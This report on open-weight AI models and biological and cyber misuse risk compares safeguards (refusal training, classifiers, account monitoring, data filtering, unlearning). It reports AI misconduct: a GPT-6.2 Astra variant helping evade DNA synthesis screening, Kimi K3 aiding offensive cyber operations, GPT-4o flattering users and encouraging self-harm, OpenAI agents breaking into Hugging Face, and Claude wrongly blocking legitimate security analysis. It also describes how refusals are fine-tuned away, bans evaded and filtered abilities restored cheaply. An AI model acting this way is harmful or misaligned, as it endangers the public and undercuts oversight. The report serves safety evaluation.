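# Evaluating open-weight language models for misuse and biological risk, and reporting the results

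## What open-weight and hosted models are

A large language model is a program that continues text. When someone types a question, the model produces an answer a short piece of text at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. A hosted model is one that people can reach only through its operator's servers, using either an app or an API, which lets other software send it requests. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is open-weight, and Claude, from the American company Anthropic, is hosted.

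The distinction matters for safety because some safeguards against harmful help run on the operator's servers and are not included when someone downloads the model. Other safeguards are part of the weights and are downloaded with them, but anyone who has the weights can change these safeguards.

### What weights are and what a download allows

A model's weights start as random numbers. During training, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and software compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts the weights slightly to improve it. Over trillions of pieces, the weights come to hold what the model has learned, from grammar to organic chemistry. This knowledge is spread across the file, so nobody can open it, find the part on a dangerous subject and delete it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that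 knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it.

The files can be very large. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released in November 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. At two bytes per weight, they take up about 5.6 terabytes, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Storing each weight in half a byte loses some precision and reduces this to 1.4 terabytes, which is still far too much for a home computer. So anyone can download the model, but running it takes a group of data-centre chips, owned or rented. Smaller models need much less hardware. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research institute Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best AI systems within a year.

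Someone with a model's weights and the hardware to run it can use the model without sending data to its developer, adapt it to a particular job, and keep a version that nobody else can alter or discontinue. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists these among the benefits of open release in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Users can also share modified copies, which the developer cannot recall. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version, but it could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open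 models.

A hosted model can later become open-weight. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on its own servers in mid-July 2026, and within three days demand had exceeded its computing capacity and it had stopped taking new subscriptions (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). TechInformed reports that Moonshot then released the weights, which lets other companies offer K3 from their own machines. Each of those companies decides which safeguards to put around the model.

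### Open-weight and open-source

"Open-weight" and "open-source" mean different things, though people often call open-weight models "open-source". Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that many "open" releases contain only the weights produced by training, whereas open source in science and software traditionally means that code, data and methods are all public. Without the training data and code, an outsider can run and modify the model but cannot rebuild it or check what went into it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also distinguishes open weights from open-source AI in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* uses "open source" more loosely, to mean only that the source code is public, so it counts Kimi as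 both open-weight and open-source.

Licences also vary in what they permit. Moonshot's licence for K3.1 Pro allows anyone to use, modify and redistribute the model, but Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* describes two conditions for large businesses. A company that sells access to the model and takes in more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot, and the biggest consumer products must display the model's name. Other licences forbid certain uses. Such terms are hard to enforce against someone who already has the files. Özcan and colleagues, for example, cite allegations that Chinese military projects used Meta's open-weight models although Meta's licence prohibited it. The potential for misuse therefore depends mainly on whether the weights are available, and the licence has little effect on it.

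### Refusal training, fine-tuning, classifiers and monitoring

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. After the model has learned from general text, the developer trains it further on examples of dangerous questions answered with a refusal. The resulting tendency to refuse is part of the weights, so every copy of the weights includes it. Refusal training does not necessarily remove the knowledge needed to answer those questions in full.

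Fine-tuning means continuing the training of a finished model on a smaller set of new examples. It costs a small fraction of what the original training did, and most of its uses are ordinary, such as teaching a model a hospital's terminology or a company's house style. Refusal training is a kind of fine-tuning, which explains why further fine-tuning can weaken it. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which well-meaning users accidentally damaged a model's safeguards with changes that looked harmless, and standard tests often failed to show the damage. Some operators also let customers fine-tune hosted models, but the operator runs the service and can inspect the data. Users can fine-tune an open-weight model without going through an operator.

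A classifier is a separate program, usually a smaller AI model, that reads text and sorts it into categories. An input classifier reads the user's request before the main model answers it, and an output classifier reads the answer before the user sees it. If either one labels the text as, for example, help with a biological weapon, the system blocks it. A developer can publish classifiers alongside its model's weights, which Casper and colleagues consider valuable, but a user who runs the model privately can leave them out.

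Account monitoring lets the operator of a hosted model see which account sent which requests, look for patterns over days or weeks, and suspend or report a user. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". It banned and reported the accounts, and CBS News attributes the discovery partly to Claude running on a system Anthropic oversees. Such oversight can also obstruct legitimate users. When staff at Hugging Face were investigating a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents, the safeguards on Claude models wrongly flagged their analysis as an attack and blocked it, so the staff used open-weight models instead.

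The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the American government, calls safeguards inside the weights "model-level" and those around the model "system-level". This distinction affects how to read test results. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI put sensitive biological questions to American models and to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and GLM-5.2 answered far more of them. But CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, while it tested the American models with the system-level safeguards that public users get, including classifiers where the developer uses them. The comparison fairly reflects what a user of each model would get, but it does not establish that Z.ai's refusal training is worse, because the American models had extra protection.

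### The strongest open models and how far they trail

Chinese companies released the strongest open-weight models of 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at that point. Kimi K3 followed a month later and, with 2.8 trillion weights, was one of the largest open models ever, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). IT之家 reports that its successor, K3.1 Pro, debuted first among open-weight models and thirteenth among all models on Agent Arena, a ranking based on real users' sessions. OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind also publish open-weight models.

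Researchers usually express how far an open model trails the best hosted models as a lag in months. The lag is D − T, where D is the open model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any hosted model had reached the same score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from a general index of benchmark results. In June 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4, a hosted model released 3.4 months earlier, but the best hosted model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The lag can therefore be short even when the gap in ability is wide, if hosted models have just improved sharply.

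In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged hosted ones by an average of four months since January. It measured this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score for general capability. The average gap on the index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Scores for individual models are less certain than that average suggests. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6, with a confidence interval from 148.4 to 159.3, and the upper end is above GPT-5.5's score.

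In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models lag hosted ones by four to seven months. The estimate covers only cyber tasks. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. The higher figure comes from simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. In one of them, a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It probably underestimates the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. Its tests of models from 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months.

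CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this range. The model matched a four-month-old hosted model on cyber tasks and a six-month-old one overall. The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) does not give a lag in months, but it reports that K3 reached step 17 of the same 32-step exercise on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models.

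Newer figures do not show the lag shrinking further. In September 2026 Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, and on 16 October it estimated six to seven months for cyber capabilities, based on GLM-5.3. A headline on the *Open source* page of the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI gives a lower figure of two to five months, credited to Hugging Face's report for autumn 2026. This figure deserves less weight than the measurements by AISI, CAISI and Epoch, because Hugging Face's business is distributing open models and the headline does not describe a method. Four to seven months seems a reasonable working figure for late 2026, with cyber towards the upper end.

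K3.1 Pro may have narrowed the gap in some areas. Moonshot reports that it scored 65.7% on a test of command-line work, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Developers' own comparisons call for some caution. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI then measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test CAISI had kept private. A lag can also be partly deliberate. Metro Libre reports that Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training, and Moonshot says this lowered the model's score on an internal test of attack skills from 90.5% to 81%.

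### Why biology gets special attention

None of these estimates measures the lag in biology, and AISI warns against inferring other capabilities from its cyber results. The little available evidence suggests a small gap. On BioMysteryBench, a biology test in Moonshot's own results table, K3.1 Pro scored 80.6 and GLM-5.3 scored 79.6, while three leading hosted models scored between 78.9 and 81.9. But the scores may be this close only because the test no longer separates strong models.

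Biology matters more than its share of everyday misuse would suggest because its worst case is so severe. Unlike a fraudulent email, which harms the people who receive it, a pathogen that passes from person to person could go on killing long after its release and far from where it began. Even a very small chance of misuse therefore carries a large expected harm. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that models outperformed PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment had failed. It is harder to establish whether such help gives an attacker real uplift, meaning more than they could achieve by other means.

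The same knowledge is useful in medicine. Vaccine developers need to understand how viruses infect cells and escape the immune system, and a model that refuses every question on the subject is no use to them. The delay before open models catch up also helps defenders less in biology than in cybersecurity. AISI argues that a lag of several months gives defenders a chance to repair their systems. A software company can often fix a flaw in that time, but a new vaccine usually takes longer to develop, test and distribute.

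Anyone who publishes or assesses an open-weight model faces three questions. Which safeguards still work once the weights are public? How should evaluators test what a determined person could make the model do, as well as what it does at release? And what should the developer report about those tests, when some details could help an attacker?

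## Which safeguards survive when the weights are released

Safeguard durability is how much effort, data and money it takes to undo a safeguard once someone has the weights. Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make this difficult. Researchers usually measure durability by counting the fine-tuning steps, each a small adjustment to the weights, that a safeguard withstands before the dangerous ability returns. Refusal training fails within a few steps, according to *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

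Durability is different from resistance to jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompt worded so that a model answers a request it would normally refuse. It leaves the weights unchanged and can work on both hosted and open-weight models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures resistance by estimating, for each model and subject, the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on many requests. Where a random search finds none, the leaderboard gives a lower bound on the cost. An open-weight model could do well on such a test and still have poor durability, because someone who can change the weights does not need a jailbreak.

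Reversibility, the developer's power to correct or withdraw a model after release, depends on who holds the copies. Even a safeguard that is very hard to remove could contain a mistake that the developer discovers too late to fix in the copies people have already downloaded.

### The safeguards compared

The table shows what each safeguard does on a hosted model and what remains of it when someone runs a downloaded copy privately.

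| Safeguard | On a hosted model | On a private copy of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model declines harmful requests, and the operator can retrain it at any time | Works by default, but fine-tuning can remove it cheaply |
| Classifiers | Block harmful requests and answers on the operator's servers | Work only if the person running the copy installs them |
| Account checks | The operator decides who may use the model and for what | None |
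| Monitoring and bans | The operator can look for patterns of misuse and close accounts | None, because the developer cannot see the requests |
| Patches | The operator can change the model for all users at once | The developer can publish a corrected version, but old copies stay as they are |
| Withdrawal | The operator can switch the model off | The developer can remove the official download, but existing copies keep working |
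| Data filtering | The model has learned less of the dangerous material | The same, until someone trains the model on that material |

Data filtering, which leaves dangerous material out of the training data, survives release better than other safeguards. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), for example, filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the omitted subject.

On a hosted model, the layers also support one another. For cyber misuse, OpenAI combines refusals, classifiers, and a later search for abuse that got past both. It also trained GPT-6 Astra with a stricter refusal setting, which it applies to users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. If a model with this feature were released, the trained behavior would still be in the weights, but users running a private copy would choose the setting instead of the operator.

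People disagree about whether open weights make safeguards easier or harder to repair. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter saying that open weights let people find and fix vulnerabilities. According to CBS News, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the opposite seemed at least as likely. Outsiders can study an open model far more closely than a hosted one, which supports the letter's claim about finding flaws. But users choose whether to install a fix, and an attacker has no reason to do so.

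A developer also cannot easily track its model after release. One proposal is to put a watermark, a hidden identifying pattern, into the weights so that investigators could recognise copies. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, notes that further changes to the weights can weaken or remove the watermark.

### How easily people remove refusals

The American research institute RAND tested several open-weight models for biosecurity risks. Steph Guerra, who leads its work on AI and biotechnology, said in an interview that the models' capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". She concluded that many capable actors could obtain a strong open model and remove its refusals.

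The interview does not include the models' names or the cost of the tampering, so it supports a general conclusion but not a precise estimate of how durable the safeguards are. Other evidence supports this conclusion. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. CBS News found more than 8,000 search results on Hugging Face under a common label for models altered to stop refusing requests, though these may include many small, old or badly damaged models.

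Suppose that removing a model's refusals takes a skilled person a week. Once that person uploads the modified model, everyone else can download it. A safeguard's durability therefore depends more on the effort needed for the first successful removal than on the skill of the average attacker, and a safeguard that most people couldn't remove themselves may stop very few of them.

Someone who removes a model's refusals is still far from carrying out an attack. Guerra describes getting information from a model as one small step, after which an attacker would face technical and practical barriers at every stage.

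### The same flaw in a hosted model and an open one

A recent case with a hosted model shows why it matters when a tester finds a flaw. SecureBio, an independent organisation that tests AI models for biological risk, received early access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes several variants of the same model. Some had all the safeguards that the public would get. One had its biological classifiers switched off, which left only the model's own refusals. Another, which OpenAI did not release, had neither of these biological safeguards.

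One test measured whether an AI agent could get around DNA synthesis screening, the checks that companies run on orders for custom-made DNA to avoid supplying parts of dangerous organisms. With the classifiers off, the early variant refused only 2.1% of the requests, whereas previous pre-release models had refused all of them. In some cases GPT-6.2 Astra replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio accepted that this could reduce the direct risk, but warned that the same help might work for a harmful sequence.

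SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October. A week later OpenAI supplied an updated variant, which refused every request in the test with the classifiers off. The public release followed on 17 November.

Ordinary users would probably not have noticed the flaw even if OpenAI had left it in, because classifiers blocked every request to the variants with full safeguards throughout. SecureBio still considered the model's own refusals important, since attackers may find ways past classifiers and operators may switch them off for trusted users. The flaw would have mattered much more in an open-weight model, because anyone running a private copy without classifiers would have had the variant that refused 2.1% of requests.

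Before release, the developer of an open model could delay the launch, retrain the refusals and ask the tester to check again, as OpenAI did. This would repair the model's default behaviour. But the GPT-6.2 Astra variant without biological safeguards scored 69.8% on the same test, so the model had the ability underneath its refusals. If an open model had the same ability, someone who removed the new refusals could probably recover much of it.

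The developer would therefore have to consider the ability itself. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents' biological skills, recommends restricting help with screening evasion in all models, with particular care for open ones. It lists measures including removing dangerous material from the training data and "unlearning", or training a model to lose knowledge it already has. A developer who finds a flaw days before launch has little time for either. Casper and colleagues note that developers may not discover that data filtering has failed until the end of a long training run, and may then have to retrain the model from scratch. They also suggest staged release, in which the developer offers limited access first and can change its safeguards or plans before publishing the weights.

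After release, the developer could publish a corrected version, ask the companies that host the model to switch to it, and warn DNA suppliers. These steps would help people who use a hosted copy or keep their software up to date, but they would not stop someone who wanted the flawed version and had already saved it. Such a person might even learn from a public warning which version to look for.

Something similar happened with Kimi K3, although the finding concerned cyber misuse. TechInformed reports that the joint British and American assessment found K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. According to *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback'* (Callahan, 2026), the two institutes published this finding on 23 July 2026, and Moonshot released the weights afterwards. Moonshot thus had the kind of warning that OpenAI had, while it could still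 change the model for everyone.

### What account monitoring can catch

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the source of its disclosure about possible biological weapons work, describes five cases.

The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered a virus to spread more easily and evade the immune system. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated. It found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform disguised where its traffic came from and used a service that does not retain users' data. The classifier had blocked the requests, but Anthropic discovered the network behind them only by investigating.

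In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers had confined this work to its weakest models, and Anthropic judged that those models gave mainly clerical help. For a third user, the much stronger Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a whole grant application about orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed this because the research focused on weakening the virus. Anthropic traced the account's logins to infrastructure it had linked to a banned group of accounts. The last two cases involved toxins, which the classifiers largely let through by design.

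Anthropic banned the accounts but does not claim to have stopped any weapons plots. It describes the users as working scientists and says it does not assert that they intended harm. In the toxin cases, it says it banned the accounts because the users accessed Claude from an unsupported region. A separate review of 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Outsiders cannot check these judgements because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries. Anthropic also sells access to hosted models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that oversight works. Even so, the cases are good evidence that an operator can find hidden users and suspicious patterns that it could not see on a private copy.

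They are also evidence of how limited bans are. The operator of the first platform regained access within days, then changed the platform to send biology requests to other companies' more permissive models. The operator also wrote a test that failed if a request Claude would normally reject reached Claude. Anthropic does not name the other models, so it is unclear whether they were open-weight. Anthropic also bans accounts routinely. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts across all its policies for the second half of 2025.

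In a surveillance case from the same disclosure, a consultant who probably worked with Mali's intelligence service used Claude to build software for monitoring about 25 million phone SIM cards. When Anthropic banned the account, the consultant lost Claude's help with design and programming, but the surveillance system kept running because it used AI models on local machines.

### Whether safeguards on open models are meaningless

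Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless" because users can bypass them. This is close to the truth for a capable attacker with a private copy, but it goes too far as a description of all use.

Most people who use an open model want it to write code or summarise documents and have no reason to alter its refusals, which stay in place unless someone removes them. The refusals also carry over, at least at first, into products that other companies build with the model. They give some protection against a person who acts on impulse or does not know that altered versions exist.

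Many people use open models, especially the largest ones, through a hosting company, which can apply the same safeguards outside the model as OpenAI or Anthropic. *The Open-Weight Problem*, a blog post about AI and biosecurity, calls the use of open-weight models "unmonitorable", which is true of private copies but not of hosted ones. However, a determined user can move to a less careful host, or rent chips and run the model themselves.

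Safeguards on hosted models also let some harmful requests through. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refused over 90%. In a case Anthropic describes, Claude refused a hacker's openly malicious requests nine times out of ten, but the hacker had more success after splitting the work into small, innocent-looking tasks. In both cases, the operator could still improve the safeguards for every user.

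Some criticism of open models is about how well they refuse before anyone tampers with them. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, calls the safeguards on Chinese models "consistently weak", citing CAISI's tests of open-weight ones. The article argues for action to hold back China's AI developers, so it is not neutral, but its complaint is reasonable to investigate. Developers can correct weak refusals with more training before release, but that alone would not make the refusals withstand later tampering.

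Guerra thinks model safeguards might stop a lone actor but would not slow down a sophisticated state weapons programme. RAND's wider strategy therefore also relies on barriers outside the model, including DNA synthesis screening, early detection of misuse, and the ability to trace an attack to whoever carried it out.

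## Safeguards built into the weights

A model keeps its knowledge when someone removes its refusals, so developers have tried two ways to build stronger safeguards into the weights. One is to filter the training data, and the other is to train a finished model to lose knowledge or resist later changes. Filtering has held up better in tests so far. But the best results come from small models, and researchers who have estimated the cost of undoing a filter put the computing time at less than $100.

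### How Deep Ignorance filtered its data

Several large developers have mentioned filtering their training data, but *Deep Ignorance* points out that none explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. The paper's team, from the research group EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, published its code, data and models.

The filter had up to two stages. Software first searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on weapons-related biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, over 90% of the total, went straight into the training data. In the optional second stage, a small classifier estimated how likely each remaining document was to be hazardous, based on its content. This stage helps because ordinary medical writing shares much of its vocabulary with dangerous research.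 The classifier processed so few documents that it used only 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

The team relied mostly on the blocklist. For the bulk of the training data, it dropped every document that the blocklist caught, 8.42% of the total. For the last phase of training, which concentrates on higher-quality and specialised text, the team tried two filters. The strict one, again using only the blocklist, dropped 9.36% of the documents, and the milder one, with the classifier, dropped 4.96%. Both removed a lot of harmless science, which the team accepted in order to miss as little hazardous material as possible.

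Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. One model was trained on unfiltered data. The others had the same design and amount of training, so differences in their scores should come from the filter. These models are small by current standards, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many weights.

### What the filtered models could and could not do

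The team measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of facts that are harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gets 46% right, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing, so the team left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also made a harder version of the test, in which a model rates each answer without seeing the others.

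On the harder version, the filtered models scored at about chance. They also scored below the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version, though circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, lowered scores further. The team tested common sense, reading and 53 academic subjects, and found no overall loss of ability outside biology.

The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of scientific text that the filter had removed. The models showed substantial resistance to learning this material for up to 10,000 steps, over ten times as long as models whose safeguards were added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text did not give the filtered models the hazardous knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking. Ordinary fine-tuning could therefore remove circuit breaking by accident, as it sometimes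 removes refusals.

Filtering gave little protection when the prompt contained the missing information. The team prepared 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and supplied the relevant summary with each one. The filtered models answered well because they could still read and reason about scientific text. Adding circuit breaking made them resist answering even when the prompt contained the answer. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

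How much this weakness matters is debatable, since many AI systems can now search the web for what they do not know. *Deep Ignorance* argues that such a system would give limited uplift, because a person with the same search tool could find the material directly. But finding a paper is easier than understanding it, and a model that explains the paper could still help a beginner. Casper and colleagues add, in favour of filtering, that a model that knows nothing about a subject may search it badly, since human experts search their own subject better than outsiders do. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

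### Why OpenAI's filtering made less difference

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filter for hazardous material and also cut several biology datasets by about half. To test whether the halving had any effect, they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model with similar scores on general tests whose biology data had not been cut in this way. They trained both models to stop refusing, so that refusals would not hide what they had learned. gpt-oss scored about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

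Wallace and colleagues concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins". They also saw a possible benefit in this result, since an attacker may gain little by adding biology data if removing it lowers a model's performance so little. That may be true of gpt-oss, but it would not apply to a model with a real gap in its knowledge.

The two projects differ most obviously in how much they removed. A scientific finding appears in the original paper, in later papers that cite it, and then in reviews and textbooks, so half of a large dataset probably still contains most of the facts. *Deep Ignorance* tried to remove the whole subject and removed a lot of harmless biology along with it.

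Model size may also affect how well filtering works, but it is unclear in which direction. The version of gpt-oss that OpenAI tested has about 120 billion weights, and a large model can learn a fact from fewer examples, so it might need a stricter filter. Casper and colleagues treat this as an unanswered question. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies of language models in which filtering had a greater effect as the models grew. The largest model in those studies had 5 billion weights, so they do not show whether the trend continues at the size of gpt-oss.

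The two teams also measured different things. WMDP-Bio mostly tests knowledge of facts. OpenAI's biology tests include finding mistakes in laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment failed, where good general reasoning can partly make up for missing facts. OpenAI also did not report on a second gpt-oss trained on the full biology data, so it had to use o4-mini for comparison, and two separately developed models can differ in many ways that affect a biology score. OpenAI's result is therefore reasonable evidence that halving some datasets achieves little, but weak evidence about strict filtering. Casper and colleagues note that model reports often leave out how much data a developer filtered, which makes such disagreements hard to resolve.

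### Moonshot's late filter for Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot filtered cyber material out of two late stages of K3.1 Pro's training, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*: mid-training, which follows the main training run, and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and software rewards its successes. IT之家 reports that Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training the earlier Kimi K3 further. K3.1 Pro therefore started with what K3 had learned before this filtering, and it probably kept much of that knowledge.

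Moonshot's evidence is that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on the company's internal cyber test, which involves finding and exploiting software flaws in a controlled environment, while a similar version trained without the measures scored 90.5%. The Indian Express notes that nobody has independently verified the results, and that K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor. In Moonshot's table, which IT之家 reproduces, another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test and GLM-5.3 scored 57.1%. The filter left K3.1 Pro capable of hacking but seems to have kept it from setting a new high among open models, which fits Moonshot's stated aim of not extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

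These scores were also measured on the model as Moonshot trained it, before anyone had tried to restore the missing skills. They are a poor guide to biology because attacking software draws on the same skills as writing and repairing it, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Casper and colleagues list this kind of overlap among the unsolved problems of filtering.

### Filtering in models of proteins and genomes

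Some open-weight models work with biological sequences instead of text. A protein language model learns from chains of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, by predicting amino acids hidden during training. A genome model does something similar with DNA. They are called language models because their method comes from text models. A protein model produces scores and sequences, which researchers use, for example, to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. It cannot hold a conversation, explain a laboratory technique or refuse a request.

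A chatbot might guide a beginner through laboratory work, while a protein model is more likely to help someone with scientific training design a new pathogen. Refusal training is of no use for protein and genome models because they do not converse, so developers have mainly relied on filtering the training data. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight genome model, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes plants, animals and people.

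Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested how well this exclusion held up in a version of Evo 2 with 7 billion weights. They fine-tuned the model on some of the excluded viruses and tested it on related ones they had held back. Within 50 steps, which took less than an hour on one data-centre chip, the model predicted the sequences of an unseen species about as well as it predicted harmless sequences from its original training. Recovery was much harder when the unseen viruses belonged to a different genus, the next grouping above species. In one such experiment, the model recovered only part of the ability after 1,000 steps, and in another it showed no significant improvement after 2,000.

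Wei and colleagues also checked how well Evo 2's predictions about mutations matched laboratory measurements. About 29 chip-hours of fine-tuning raised the correlation from 0.034 to 0.164, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking. The new correlation is still low, but it is close to that of an unfiltered protein model.

Evo 2 has no unfiltered version, so this study could not establish how much ability the filter had removed. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, addressed this in October 2026 by training their own filtered and unfiltered protein models in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights. Their strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives from the training data. Performance fell on viral proteins but stayed almost the same on other proteins. The unfiltered models improved faster with size, so the gap between them and the filtered models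 widened. A somewhat milder filter removed almost two-thirds of the improvement that the unfiltered model gained from its larger size when predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins.

Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored the lost performance at every model size, using at most 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the amount in the original training. The table shows the computation needed to fully restore the models' ability to predict hidden parts of viral proteins, and its cost in dollars. One exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations. Maiwald and colleagues give the dollar figure for the largest model, and the other dollar figures use the same assumptions about chip speed and price.

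| Weights in the model | Computation needed (exaFLOPs) | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under 0.04 | Under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 | $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 | $47 to $79 |

The cost of restoring a model rises with its size because each token takes more computation and there is more lost performance to regain. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. Between the two largest models in the table, it grew roughly in proportion to size. If that continued, which nobody has tested, restoring a model 100 times larger than the biggest one would cost between $5,000 and $8,000, which might deter a casual user but not a well-funded group.

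The estimates have other limits. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and used a single design. It may be possible to restore performance with fewer resources than they used. Their tests measure skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm. Filtering also had uneven effects. In the largest model under the milder filter, one virus family accounted for more than three-quarters of the loss in predicting sequences.

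The cost also excludes finding the right data. For proteins this makes little difference, because most of the relevant sequences are public. But Maiwald and colleagues see some hope in the need for data. Their models needed data from a given virus family to perform well on it and did not generalize from other families, much as Evo 2 generalized poorly from one genus to another. Restricting access to the most dangerous sequence data might therefore protect these models better than filtering alone.

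### Training a model to forget or to resist

Filtering does not help once a model has learned the hazardous material. Unlearning methods, such as circuit breaking, train the finished model to do badly on a chosen subject while keeping its performance on everything else. Tamper-resistant training prepares the model for an attack, often by simulating harmful fine-tuning during training and adjusting the weights so that the simulated attack achieves less.

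These methods have performed poorly in independent tests. Casper and colleagues write that developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, even the best last only several hundred steps. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Casper and colleagues suggest that later training may be fundamentally unable to remove some knowledge and may only make it harder to reach, in which case a small amount of further training would bring it back.

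*Deep Ignorance* also tried teaching its models false information about hazardous biology. This slowed later fine-tuning slightly at best, and it often raised the models' scores on the hazardous-knowledge test. The paper suggests that the false texts may have familiarised the models with biology in general and so helped them guess.

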